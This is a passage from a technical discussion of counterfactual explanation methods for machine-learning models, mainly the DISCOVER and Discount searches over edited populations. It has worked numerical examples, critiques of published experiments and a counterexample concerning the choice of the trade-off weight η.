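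Unlike FOCUS, which is several years old, the 2026 work on tree ensembles discussed here uses the flat regions directly instead of smoothing the trees. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) goes through the trees one at a time. In each tree it picks a branch that the person can still reach within a budget of effort, restricts the edited row to that branch's region, and adds the lowest leaf value still reachable there to a running total. The final total is a guaranteed minimum score for every edit within the budget in the remaining region. If it is positive, the nearest point of that region is a valid counterfactual. This takes milliseconds per person, but it can miss counterfactuals that exist.

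Hossain and colleagues' CERBO also has a goal for the whole population: a recourse rate, which is the share of rejected people who could reverse the decision with acceptable effort. However, CERBO trains a new model to reach a requested rate, whereas a distributional counterfactual explains an existing model. A recourse rate also counts everyone above the threshold equally. If a customer's matched target is 0.6, a guaranteed minimum output of 0.6 still allows an output of 0.95, which the output distance would penalise. Following each tree down to a single leaf avoids this because the leaf values then add up to the exact score, but the search would have to choose branches that bring the score close to the target instead of making it as high as possible.

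*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) also avoids approximation. It treats a boosted ensemble as an exactly linear function of its leaf values, which reduces contrastive explanation to subtraction. The leaf values still jump as the features change, so this doesn't show which way to change a feature.

### Training a differentiable copy

An analyst who can query a model but can't access its internals could train a neural network to reproduce its outputs, then run Discount on the network. The resulting edits may work only on the network and not on the original model. This is worse than ordinary prediction error, because the search looks for edits that bring the network's outputs close to the target distribution, and some edits do so only because the network is wrong.

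Counterfactuals found using a copy of a model can fail on the original. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) used LORE as one of their baselines. LORE fits a simple set of rules to the model's behaviour around one row and derives a counterfactual from the rules. Across five datasets, the original models gave the intended label to an average of only 10% to 26% of LORE's counterfactuals, which Samoilescu et al. attribute to a poor local approximation. A well-trained neural network may do much better, since LORE's copy is only a set of rules and they cut one of its sampling settings tenfold to save time.

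For a population, the triangle inequality limits the damage:

√(output distance on the original) ≤ √(output distance on the copy) + root-mean-square error of the copy on the edited rows.

If the output distance measured on the copy is 0.0025 and the copy's typical error is 0.1, the true distance could be as high as (0.05 + 0.1)² = 0.0225, nine times the measured value. The same bound applies to a smoothed tree.

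The kind of error matters as well as its size. If the copy overestimates every output by 0.1, the match can look perfect when the true distance is 0.01. But if it predicts 0.6 and 0.8 for two customers whose true outputs are 0.8 and 0.6, the predicted distribution is exactly right even though each prediction is off by 0.2. In a search for a different label, either kind of error would matter only if it moved a prediction across the decision threshold.

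Label agreement, which Lucic and colleagues report, is therefore a poor test of a copied model for this purpose. Squared error is a better test, and it should be measured on the edited rows, since a copy can be accurate on the factual sample but wrong where the search ends. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) takes this approach for single explanations, measuring a copy's squared disagreement with the original model at different distances from the input being explained.

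The copy can also improve during the search. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) trains a copy together with a network that generates counterfactuals. It then queries the original models on the generated rows, retrains the copy on the outputs and refines the generator. An analyst could do the same with Discount by querying the original on each edited population and retraining the copy before the next round. Those queries also give the true output distance, which would show whether the gap between copy and original was closing.

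### Estimating the gradient from queries

Another option is to estimate the slope by querying the model at nearby inputs. The method of finite differences changes one feature at a time:

slope for feature p ≈ [b(x + h·e_p) − b(x − h·e_p)] / (2h),

where h is the length of the probe and e_p is a step of one unit in feature p alone. With d features this takes 2d queries per row. The alternative is to change all the features at once in m random directions and average the results:

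estimated gradient = (1/m) Σ_j [(b(x + h·u_j) − b(x)) / h] · u_j,

where each u_j is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This can use fewer queries, but it is noisy. For a linear model, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/m times the squared length of the true gradient. With 20 features, 21 random probes leave an error as large as the gradient itself, and cutting the error to 10% takes 2,100. Finite differences would be exact for the same model after 40 queries.

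Each person's output depends only on their own row, so a search can perturb every row at once, record the outputs separately, and estimate a small gradient for each person. For a sample of 100 people with three features, these estimates have an error factor of 4/m. An estimator that treats Q as a single black-box function of all 300 editable values has an error factor of 301/m, so it needs about 75 times as many probes for the same accuracy. The gaps and the matching need no estimate because they are computed from the model's actual outputs.

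On a staircase, everything depends on the length of the probe. Take the customer with a discount of 0.3 again, and the split at 0.5:

- With h = 0.1, the queries are at 0.2 and 0.4. Both return 0.2, so the estimated slope is 0.
- With h = 0.25, the queries are at 0.05 and 0.55. They return 0.2 and 0.8, so the estimated slope is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

The second estimate has the correct sign, but its size depends partly on the probe length h. With h = 0.3, it would be 1.0. A long probe can also skip an important region. If predicted spending fell back to 0.2 for discounts above 0.54, the query at 0.55 would miss the high band.

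Random probes vary in length, which reduces this problem. On average, they give the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is an average of the original outputs nearby. For a single split, the blurred step nearly matches the FOCUS sigmoid with σ = 1.7/h. Choosing a probe length therefore involves the same tradeoff as choosing the sigmoid's sharpness, but probing only requires querying the model.

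In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) repair counterfactuals for models that keep changing as new data arrive. One of their models is a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a data stream. They query the model at random points around an existing counterfactual, fit a weighted linear regression to the results, and move the counterfactual along the fitted slope while also pulling it towards the original row.

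On average, 99.3% of these counterfactuals were valid at the end of the stream. A variant that skipped the slope estimate and moved towards recent examples of the wanted class reached 99.5%, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimated slopes were necessary.

Two details of this method would cause problems for a population. Kostrzewa and colleagues' regression has no intercept, so on a flat step where every probe returns 0.2, chance imbalances among the probes still produce a slope. Subtracting b(x) from each output first, as in the formula above, removes this error. They also rescale the slope to a length of 1 before combining it with the pull towards the original. This is reasonable for one row, but in a population the size of the slope determines how far each row should move relative to the others.

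### Learning to edit by reinforcement learning

Samoilescu and colleagues avoid a separate search for each row by training a neural network, the actor, to produce counterfactuals directly. It receives a row, the model's current prediction, the wanted prediction and any limits on the features. The training works as follows:

1. The actor proposes an edited row, with some random noise added.
2. The model makes a prediction for the edited row. The reward is 1 if the label is the wanted one and 0 otherwise. For a numerical output, the reward depends on how close it is to the target.
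3. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the proposed edit.
4. The actor adjusts its weights to raise the critic's prediction, while penalties keep the edited row close to the original and realistic.

The critic serves as a copy of the reward that is differentiable even though the model isn't. The method needs only the model's predictions and a dataset to train the networks on. Across five datasets, with models including random forests and XGBoost, between 87% and 99% of the counterfactuals had the intended label on average. Training took 100,000 steps with batches of 128 rows. After that, the actor can produce a batch of counterfactuals at once.

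The simplest reward for a population would be the negative of Q, but this is one number for the whole table and doesn't show which edits helped. Row scores would be more informative. With the transport plans fixed, each row's reward could be the negative of its output score. However, a row's matched target changes when other rows overtake it, so the same edit can earn different rewards in different populations. Giving the actor the matched target as an input would help, and the design already has a place for it.

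The input distance is easier to include. It involves only the edited and factual rows, so the sliced distance could replace the row-by-row closeness penalty without further queries. Even so, training involves about 12.8 million edited rows, which is hard to justify for a single population. It makes more sense for an analyst who wants to explain many samples, or try many target distributions, with the same model.

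### Encoding the model as logic

In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) translate the model into logical formulas. For the retailer's split, the formulas would set the output to 0.8 if the discount is above 0.5 and to 0.2 otherwise. They add a formula requiring the edited row to lie within a distance δ of the original, then use an automated solver to check whether any row satisfies all the formulas. They halve δ if one does and raise it if none does, repeating the check until they have narrowed down the smallest distance that works.

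With distances scaled to between 0 and 1, ten such questions locate the nearest counterfactual to within 0.001. The solver also proves that no counterfactual exists below a certain distance, which none of the gradient substitutes above can do. Karimi and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it works for any model that can be written as a simple program. But it needs the whole program, so it is not model-agnostic in the sense of needing only the model's outputs.

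Exact search is slow. For random forests, the average time per person ranged from 3 to 108 seconds, depending on the dataset, the distance and the precision. For a neural network with just two hidden layers of ten units, the slowest average was over 12 hours.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces an exact method based on constraint programming, which searches over finite sets of options, and compares it with three other exact methods on ten datasets. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), judges constraint programming the most versatile for tree ensembles but prefers MaxSAT, a form of logical optimisation, for forests in which each tree casts one vote. For neural networks with ReLU activations, *DASH* (2026) notes that an exact encoding exists but finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard, so no known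 method is fast in every case.

A population makes the problem much larger. A direct encoding needs a copy of the model for every row and yes-or-no variables that match rows to targets. With 50 rows, there are 2,500 possible pairs on the output side and another 2,500 for each random direction on the input side, or 27,500 with ten directions. The distances are also squared, whereas Karimi and colleagues use distances that linear formulas can express.

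A more practical approach would alternate between two steps, as Discount does. With the transport plans fixed, Q splits into row scores, and each row becomes a separate problem small enough for an exact solver that handles squared terms. The search would find the best edit for every row, sort again to update the plans, and repeat, with neither step able to raise Q.

An exact solver applied to each row would cross the flat steps that stop gradient descent, but it could still settle on a poor population. In the earlier two-customer example, where the best solution required customer A to overtake customer B, the solver would move A to its matched target of 0.6 and stop there, as gradient descent does. It would prove each row optimal only under the current matching, so a different matching could still allow a better population.

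## Proposing edited populations and keeping the best

DISCOVER makes random edits to a few rows, runs the model on the results, and keeps the edited population with the lowest Q. It doesn't use the model's gradient or a substitute for it. It computes every candidate's Q from the model's actual outputs, so the errors of a smoothed or copied model can't affect the search.

### One iteration of DISCOVER

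DISCOVER keeps the objective of You, Cao and colleagues and changes only the way the search lowers it. Gu and colleagues start each run from 50 factual rows and repeat these steps:

1. Run the model on the current rows, sort to find the transport plans, and update the trade-off weight η.
2. Compute the row scores and open the k highest-scoring rows for editing. The other rows stay as they are for this iteration.
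3. Compute the guidance field, which is the gradient of the input distance alone. It biases the random edits.
4. Generate M candidate populations, each of which changes h features in each open row.
5. Compute Q for every candidate and for the unchanged population, and keep whichever has the lowest.

This example runs one iteration on the four customers, using the linear model with η = 0.5 and k = 2. Customers 1 and 3 have the highest row scores, so DISCOVER makes their rows editable. Suppose it generates three candidates, each with new discounts for both customers. The input distances use the same three directions as before.

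| Population | Customer 1's discount | Customer 3's discount | Input distance | Output distance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.0750 | 0.0375 |
| Candidate A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0057 | 0.0250 | 0.0154 |
| Candidate B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0023 | 0.0625 | 0.0324 |
| Candidate C | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0023 | 0.0850 | 0.0436 |

DISCOVER keeps candidate A. Candidate B would also have been better than the unchanged population, even though it moves customer 3 the wrong way, because the gain from customer 1 is larger than the loss from customer 3. If C had been the only candidate, DISCOVER would have left the population unchanged.

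DISCOVER evaluates only the result of an edit, so it can make progress in some cases where gradient descent gets stuck. In the earlier two-customer example, gradient descent stopped with customer A's output at 0.6 because the output distance would have risen before A overtook customer B. DISCOVER can move A's output past that rise in a single edit. If we ignore the input distance, any proposal that takes A's output from 0.6 to between 0.66 and 0.94 lowers Q, because DISCOVER sorts the outputs again before computing Q.

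### Proposals for numbers and categories

For numerical features, DISCOVER picks a random direction inside a cone whose axis is the negative of the guidance field. The cone's half-angle φ is the largest angle allowed between the direction and the axis. DISCOVER then draws a step size λ between 0 and a maximum, multiplies it by each feature's range, and clips any value that falls outside the range.

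Suppose incomes run from £20,000 to £70,000 and ages from 20 to 70. With λ at 0.1, a direction with weights of 0.6 on income and 0.8 on age raises income by £3,000 and age by 4 years. This would take a 68-year-old applicant to 72, so clipping sets the age to 70.

Scaling by the range makes steps in pounds and years comparable, but it is sensitive to outliers. One applicant with an income of £1 million would make everyone's income steps about 20 times larger. Clipping treats each feature separately, so it can't rule out impossible combinations. In the heart-disease data, a proposal could keep both blood pressure readings within their ranges but put the lower reading above the upper one.

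Categories have no natural direction to move in, so DISCOVER creates one. Before the search starts, it assigns each category of a feature a short list of random numbers, called an embedding, which stays fixed throughout. To propose a new category, it starts from the current category's embedding, takes a step in a direction biased by the guidance field, and draws a category at random. The probability of drawing category v is proportional to

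exp(−squared distance from v's embedding to the new point / τ),

where τ is a temperature (unrelated to the step size or smoothing setting that used this letter earlier). The current category is always an option, and the analyst can exclude categories that would make no sense.

Suppose a customer rents, and after the step the squared distances to renting, owning and living rent-free are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

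| Temperature τ | Rent | Own | Live rent-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 5 | 36% | 34% | 31% |

DISCOVER mostly picks the nearest category at a low temperature and picks almost evenly among categories at a high one. Either way, it computes Q with the customer in a real category. This avoids a problem with Discount, where an in-between value can look promising but lose its benefit when rounded to a real category.

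The embeddings are random, so the distances between categories mean nothing. If owning happens to be far from renting, the search will rarely propose that change at a low temperature, however useful it would be. The guidance also has little meaning here, because it is a gradient with respect to the columns of the table, and the random numbers are unrelated to those columns. An analyst could instead place categories close together when the model gives them similar outputs, which would take only a few extra queries.

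DISCOVER has a Monte Carlo variant, which draws candidates at random, and a genetic variant. The genetic variant uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps good candidates, combines parts of them and makes random changes to the results. GeCo, an earlier system by Suciu and colleagues, had already used a genetic algorithm to find counterfactuals with as few changes as possible. When Gu and colleagues compared the two DISCOVER variants on the heart-disease data with a random forest, both reached a similar Q on average, but the Monte Carlo runs varied noticeably more.

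### Q cannot rise, but the search can stall

The unchanged population is always among the candidates, as candidate 0. As long as η stays fixed, this guarantees that an iteration can't make Q worse:

Q(new population) = the smallest Q among candidates 0, 1, …, M

≤ Q(candidate 0) = Q(current population).

This is Gu and colleagues' Proposition 3.2. It holds for any model and any way of generating proposals, but that generality also makes it weak, since even a search that rejected every proposal would satisfy it.

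In particular, the proposition gives no convergence rate. A rate needs an assumption about how often proposals succeed. Suppose each candidate has at least a probability p of lowering Q by δ or more, independently of the others. An iteration then succeeds with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^M. Since Q can't fall below zero, the expected number of iterations for which this can stay true is at most

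starting Q / (δ · (1 − (1 − p)^M)).

With a starting Q of 0.0375, a δ of 0.0005, a p of 0.05 and 20 candidates, that is about 117 iterations. After that, improvements of this size must have become rarer. But the method does not prevent p from reaching zero while the population is still far from the target.

For example, suppose a model gives each customer a hard label, 1 if their discount is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The four customers have discounts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so all four are labelled 0, but the retailer wants them all labelled 1. The output distance is 1, and at η = 0.5, Q is 0.5.

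Raising customer 4's discount from 0.4 to 0.45 moves it in the right direction but doesn't change the label. The output distance stays at 1 and the input distance rises to 0.0006, so Q rises to 0.5003 and DISCOVER rejects the step. The next iteration starts again from 0.4. If the largest allowed step is 0.05, no proposal for any customer can succeed.

With a maximum step of 0.3, customer 4 can cross the threshold in one step. A new discount of 0.51 lowers Q to 0.377, so DISCOVER accepts it. Customer 1 still can't cross, because that takes a step of more than 0.4 and DISCOVER rejects every partial step. At η = 1, a partial step would tie with changing nothing, so the tie-breaking rule would decide whether customer 1 could move gradually towards the threshold.

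Scores between 0 and 1 make this kind of stall less likely, because a small step can bring a visible improvement. The score of a large tree ensemble has many small jumps, so DISCOVER has a better chance of reaching the next one. But some jumps happen only when two features change together. If a leaf requires both a higher discount and more recommendations, changing either one alone only adds to the input distance.

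Choosing rows by score can also stall the search. In the hard-label example, all four rows have the same score. If k is 1 and ties go to the first row listed, DISCOVER opens customer 1 at every iteration and never tries customer 4, who would be easy to change. More generally, a row that no proposal can improve keeps its high score and stays in the top k. Once there are k such rows, no other row is chosen. Sampling rows with probability proportional to their scores would prevent this.

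This possibility makes one of Gu and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. They plotted which rows DISCOVER opened over a run and found that it repeatedly chose a small set, which they take as a sign of those rows' persistent influence. The same pattern would appear if the search kept choosing rows it couldn't improve. In the plotted run, other rows also entered the top k over time and the scores fell overall, so the search as a whole had not stalled. Counting the accepted edits for each row would show which explanation is right.

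The guarantee also applies only while η is fixed, and DISCOVER updates η during the search. In the earlier table of edits, Q for the single edit to customer 1 doubled between η = 0.2 and η = 0.5, although the population was the same. A changing η can even reverse progress. The search could move to the exact match while η is 0.5 and return to the single edit once η falls to 0.2, because each move lowers Q under the current η.

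This probably explains why Q fluctuates in some of Gu and colleagues' plots. They attribute the fluctuations to large edits or a lack of guidance. But if η were fixed, DISCOVER would reject a bad edit, and Q would level off instead of rising. Drawing new random directions at each iteration could also make Q rise, although they assume in their complexity analysis that the directions stay the same.

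### What the guidance field contributes

The guidance field is the same input gradient that Discount uses, so it is zero at the start, when the edited and factual samples are identical. The cone then has no axis, and an implementation needs a separate rule for choosing a direction, such as picking one uniformly at random. Code that divides the guidance by its length without checking for this case would divide by zero.

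The same problem returns later in the run, because many unedited rows still match their own factual values. Suppose a first edit raises customer 1's discount from 0.1 to 0.25. With the usual three directions, the negative guidance for each customer is:

| Customer | Discount | Recommendation intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0173 | −0.0120 |
| 2 | −0.0167 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Customers 3 and 4 have no guidance. Customer 1's guidance points back towards a lower discount, as expected. It also points towards fewer recommendations, because one of the three directions mixes the two features, even though customer 1's recommendations haven't changed. Customer 2's discount hasn't changed either, but the guidance would lower it from 0.2 towards the old minimum of 0.1, which it is now matched to.

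These directions are wrong for the output, because lower discounts reduce predicted spending and both customers need it to increase. A cone contains no direction that raises customer 1's output if its half-angle is below 82°, or customer 2's if it is below 63°. A narrow cone would therefore stop both customers from moving any closer to the target.

On a smooth model, the guidance field conflicts most with improving the output at the best trade-off between input distance and output distance. The weighted pulls of the two distances cancel exactly there, so the guidance points directly away from the change that would improve the output. The guidance can help the search undo unnecessary changes, but it contains no information about how the model responds. The output improves only through proposals that happen to point the right way and the selection step that keeps them.

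If this is right, removing the guidance should increase the input distance and leave the output distance much the same. Gu and colleagues tested this on five datasets, using the Monte Carlo variant with k = 1 and h = 3. They compared guidance for all features, numerical features only, categorical features only, and no features.

(Their results table is easy to misread. Its caption describes the four settings as sets of editable features, and it labels the last one "No editing". But the populations in that row differ from the factual sample, with an input distance of 0.163 on the German loan records, so DISCOVER must have edited them. Their account of the set-up describes this setting as having no guidance.)

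Without guidance, the input distance was higher on all five datasets. On HELOC, the home-equity credit data, it rose from 0.0960 to 0.1605, and on the German loan records from 0.1126 to 0.1631. The output distance showed no consistent change:

| Dataset | Output distance with guidance | Output distance without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.0281 | 0.0285 |
| Heart disease | 0.0194 | 0.0155 |
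| HELOC | 0.0597 | 0.0573 |
| German loans | 0.0430 | 0.0419 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.0257 | 0.0291 |

The output distance was slightly lower without guidance on three datasets and slightly higher on two. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about ±0.018 for each HELOC figure. Guidance is still useful because it keeps the edits small, as its formula suggests. On HELOC, it cut the input distance by 40% and barely changed the output distance.

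Gu and colleagues also plot runs on the German data in which removing the guidance made both distances worse. The averages in the table don't show this effect for the output distance, so it may depend on the model or the run.

The benefit looks smaller when input change is measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another way of comparing two distributions. On HELOC, guidance lowered MMD by only 5%, from 0.0295 to 0.0280. Perhaps guidance mainly stops a few rows from moving very far. That would lower a measure based on squared distances much more than MMD, which in its common forms barely increases once a row has already moved far.

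The results for categorical features are less encouraging. On the German data, guidance for numerical features alone gave an input distance of 0.104, slightly better than guidance for all features. Guidance for categorical features alone gave 0.189, worse than the 0.163 without any guidance. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't show that categorical guidance does harm, but there is no evidence that it helps either. This might be expected because the embeddings are random.

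### How many rows to edit at once

DISCOVER accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, so a good edit to one row can be rejected because of bad edits to others. Suppose a random edit has a 0.3 probability of helping its row, independently of the other rows.

| Rows edited | Probability that every edit helps | Candidates needed for an even chance of one such success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
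| 3 | 0.027 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | about 117,000 |

A candidate can still lower Q when some of its edits raise it, as candidate B did. If each good edit lowers Q by as much as each bad edit raises it, a candidate lowers Q only when it has more good edits than bad ones. The probability of that is 0.3 for one edited row, 0.22 for three and 0.05 for ten. It falls much more slowly, but larger candidates still fail more often.

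They also change the input more for each unit of output gain. Suppose the model is linear and each of k open rows moves the same distance in a random direction. For a fixed number of candidates, the best one's output gain grows only like √k, because good and bad edits partly cancel, while the input distance it adds grows roughly like k. Going from 3 open rows to 12 therefore roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the added input distance.

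The search can reduce this waste without extra queries by mixing edits from different candidates, because the model's output for a row depends only on that row. In the first example, suppose only candidates B and C were available. B has the better edit for customer 1 and C has the better edit for customer 3. Combining the two gives a Q of 0.0183, compared with 0.0324 for B and 0.0436 for C.

With the transport plans fixed, the search can use row scores to choose the lowest-scoring version of each row, including the unchanged one. The total can't exceed the current Q, and sorting again can only lower it further. With three open rows and ten proposals for each, there is a 92% chance that every row has at least one helpful edit, but only a 24% chance that at least one of ten whole candidates has helpful edits in all three. The genetic variant can also benefit from mixing, but it finds the combinations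 partly by chance. Comparing whole candidates as well would still let the search jump over changes of rank.

Gu and colleagues tested row budgets of 3, 10 and 20 with the genetic variant. The result was clearest on the German data with XGBoost, where increasing the budget from 3 rows to 20 raised the input distance from 0.086 to 0.253 and the output distance from 0.003 to 0.081. On COMPAS with a support vector machine, increasing it from 3 rows to 10 raised the input distance from 0.27 to 0.50.

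But a larger budget sometimes gave a smaller output distance. On HELOC with a support vector machine, the distance was 0.057 with 3 rows and 0.039 with 10. On the heart-disease data with XGBoost, it was 0.0033 with 3 rows and slightly lower, 0.0027, with 10.

These averages come from only three random seeds, so they are very uncertain. For example, the input distance for COMPAS with XGBoost and a budget of 3 is 0.31 ± 0.54, a range that extends below zero even though a squared distance can't be negative. The sweeps also kept the evaluation budget fixed, even though larger edits need more candidates to find a good combination. The results support a small k for the number of candidates that Gu and colleagues used, but a larger k might do well with more candidates or with row-by-row mixing.

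### How many features to edit in each row

In a separate set of runs with the Monte Carlo variant, Gu and colleagues varied h, the number of features that DISCOVER changes in each open row. Raising h from one to eight brought the outputs closer to the target and usually moved the inputs further from the originals. The last column below gives Q at equal weights, computed from the average distances.

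| Dataset and model | h | Input distance | Output distance | Q at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans, random forest | 1 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.106 |
| German loans, random forest | 8 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.075 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 1 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 8 | 0.074 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| HELOC, random forest | 1 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| HELOC, random forest | 8 | 0.122 | 0.013 | 0.067 |
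| HELOC, neural network | 1 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| HELOC, neural network | 8 | 0.169 | 0.004 | 0.086 |

On the German data, using eight features instead of one cut the output distance by almost two-thirds and hardly increased the input distance. This could be because useful edits there require several features to change together, though the experiment doesn't test that. In the other three cases, the output distance fell by less than the input distance rose, so using one feature gives the lower Q at equal weights.

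Gu and colleagues also tried two and four features, but the lowest Q at equal weights comes from either one feature or eight in all four cases. On HELOC, four features did worse than eight on both distances with both models. These averages don't support their claim that intermediate values of h often give the best trade-off. Many of the differences are within the uncertainty, so the best setting probably has to be found by trial on each dataset.

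Changing more features per row may also make the search more consistent. On HELOC with LightGBM, runs that changed eight features per row converged faster than runs that changed two. Their Q and output distance also varied less from seed to seed, though their input distance varied slightly more.

### Whether the edits are sparse

An explanation that changes only a few rows is easier to read and act on. The row budget k doesn't guarantee such an explanation, because it limits only how many rows DISCOVER may edit in one iteration, and the next iteration can edit different rows. With 50 rows and a budget of 3, 17 iterations are enough to change every row.

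As the highest-scoring rows get closer to their targets, their scores fall and other rows replace them in the top k, so a successful run tends to spread its edits across more rows. A long, successful run may change nearly all of them, but most may stay unchanged if the run stops early.

The March 2026 version of Gu and colleagues' paper describes the edits as sparse. The June revision says the method doesn't assume sparsity, which describes the algorithm more accurately. As evidence that the edits are concentrated, Gu and colleagues plot the input distance of each row for 40 people in the COMPAS data, and a few rows account for much of the total. But the plot doesn't show how many rows were edited, because a row can have an input score without having changed, as customer 2 did, and many small edits may add little to the total.

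An analyst could limit how many rows the whole explanation changes by keeping a list of every row that differs from the factual sample. Once the list reached the limit, the search would open only rows already on it, or would restore one row before opening another. Q still couldn't rise at a fixed η, because the search could always leave the population unchanged.

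## Setting the trade-off and certifying the result

Discount and DISCOVER both minimise Q for a given trade-off weight η, but users seldom know which η to choose. A retailer, for example, can more easily decide how much its pattern of discounts may change and how close predicted spending must come to the target. Discount therefore uses two limits set by the user, U_x on the input distance and U_y on the output distance, and adjusts η during the search to meet them. DISCOVER uses the same limits, the same rule for η and the same final check on the result.

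### The constrained problem

You et al. look for the edited population x and the largest probability P that satisfy

P ≤ Pr[ SW²(x, x′) < U_x ]

P ≤ Pr[ W²(b(x), y*) < U_y ]

P ≥ 1 − α/2.

The first two are chance constraints, meaning they must hold with some minimum probability. You et al. set α to 0.1, so each distance must stay below its limit with at least 95% probability.

The probabilities arise because You et al. treat the edited rows as a sample from a larger population, whose distances may differ from those of the sample. The distances for a fixed list of 50 edited rows involve no probability, since each is a single number that is either below its limit or not.

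Each solver computes an upper confidence limit for both distances (a "bound" from here on, to distinguish it from the user's limits, U_x and U_y) and accepts the population if neither bound exceeds its limit, rather than maximising P. You et al. describe this check as equivalent to the chance constraints, but a bound can be far above the distance it covers, so a population can fail the check without breaking either limit.

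If the final population fails, both solvers return nothing. Discount has a small flaw, because it computes the bounds before its last gradient step but returns the rows from after that step. The difference is tiny if the search has converged, but it could matter if the search ran out of iterations.

### Choosing η from the remaining gaps

Let a be U_x minus the input bound, and b be U_y minus the output bound. A negative gap means that the bound is over its limit. The rule has four cases:

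| Input gap a | Output gap b | Rule | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.15 | b/(a + b) | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | a/(a + b) | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | −0.15 | highest allowed value | 1 |
| −0.05 | 0.15 | lowest allowed value | 0 |

In the first case both bounds are too high. The output bound exceeds its limit by three times as much as the input bound, so it gets three-quarters of the weight. In the second case both are acceptable, and the input distance gets more weight because it is closer to its limit. If only one bound is too high, the search concentrates on that one.

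In the heart-disease run by You and colleagues, η stayed at 1 for the first 57 iterations, so the input distance had no effect on the search until the output bound met its limit.

The rule compares gaps measured in different units. COLA's default limits are 0.4 for the input distance and 0.02 for the output distance. If each distance is half its limit, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.01, and the rule gives η = 0.95. Dividing each gap by its limit first would give η = 0.5, which better reflects the user's stated limits.

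To stop η from jumping around, You et al. confine it to an interval [l, r] that shrinks at every iteration. COLA starts with l = 0.15 and r = 1 and rescales the rule's result to fit, so 0.75 becomes 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.79. The procedure, interval narrowing, then moves one end of the interval:

- If η is above the midpoint, l rises by κ(r − l).
- Otherwise, r falls by κ(r − l).

κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the interval narrows. If the interval starts at [0, 1] and κ = 0.1, an η of 0.75 narrows it to [0.1, 1].

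A long first phase can leave η stuck near 1. If the output bound is too high for 57 iterations, as in the heart-disease run, each iteration puts η at the top of the interval and l keeps rising. With κ = 0.1, the interval shrinks from [0, 1] to about [0.998, 1], and the input distance can never get more than 0.3% of the weight, even if it later exceeds its limit. With κ = 0.01, the interval would still be [0.44, 1]. But a small κ weakens the convergence guarantee for Discount, whose extra constant Δ is proportional to 1/κ. It would be safer to start narrowing the interval only after the search has found an acceptable population.

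You et al. also offer set shrinking, which picks η from a finite list and deletes each value after using it. This can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the list runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and the output bound starts too high. The search uses 0.9, then 0.8, and so on, until after eight iterations only 0.1 is left. For the rest of the run, it gives the output distance only a tenth of the weight, although that was the distance it needed to reduce. Repeating values in the list helps, but the user would have to guess how many copies the search will need.

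### Whether some η always works

You et al. justify the search over η with a theorem. They claim that if any population satisfies the constraints, then for some η the population that minimises Q is also optimal for the constrained problem. Gu and colleagues cite this result as the reason for adapting η.

The proof assumes that the minimiser of Q changes continuously as η changes. Nothing in the problem guarantees this. Suppose there are only three candidate populations and both limits are 0.7:

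| Candidate | Input distance | Output distance | Within both limits? | Q at η = 0.3 | Q at η = 0.5 | Q at η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | No | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Only B is acceptable, but its Q is 0.6 for every η. A has a Q of η and C has a Q of 1 − η, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or less, and B never minimises Q. The minimiser switches from A to C as η passes 0.5.

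A small decision tree produces this situation. One customer has a single feature at 0 and a target output of 1. The tree returns 0 for feature values below 0.775, 0.225 for values from 0.775 up to but not including 1, and 1 for values of 1 or more. The nearest feature values that give these three outputs are 0, 0.775 and 1. The squared distances for these three options match those of A, B and C, to within rounding.

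If the minimiser did change continuously, the search could always find an acceptable population. As η rose from 0 to 1, the minimiser's input distance would rise from 0 without skipping any values. It would either equal the input distance of a known acceptable population at some η or still be smaller at η = 1. In both cases, the minimiser's output distance could not be larger than the known population's, or the known population would have a lower Q. The minimiser would therefore be within both limits too. The proof's final step, from acceptable to optimal, would still be unjustified, because Q doesn't include the probability P that the original problem maximises.

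The counterexample is less damaging for larger populations. With two identical customers, the search could move one to 1 and leave the other at 0. Both distances would then be 0.5, which is within both limits, and the result would tie for the lowest Q at η = 0.5. With 50 different customers, each may cross a threshold at a different η, so the population can change in smaller jumps, though tight limits can still fall inside one of them.

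The search could avoid this problem by replacing the weighted sum with the larger of two ratios, the input distance divided by U_x and the output distance divided by U_y, and minimising that. The three candidates score 1.43, 0.86 and 1.43, so this selects B. You's conference slides describe a similar aim, adjusting η to maximise the smaller of the two gaps. B's smaller gap is the best, at 0.1 compared with −0.3 for the others, but adjusting η can't select B. DISCOVER could minimise the larger ratio directly, since it only has to compare candidates.

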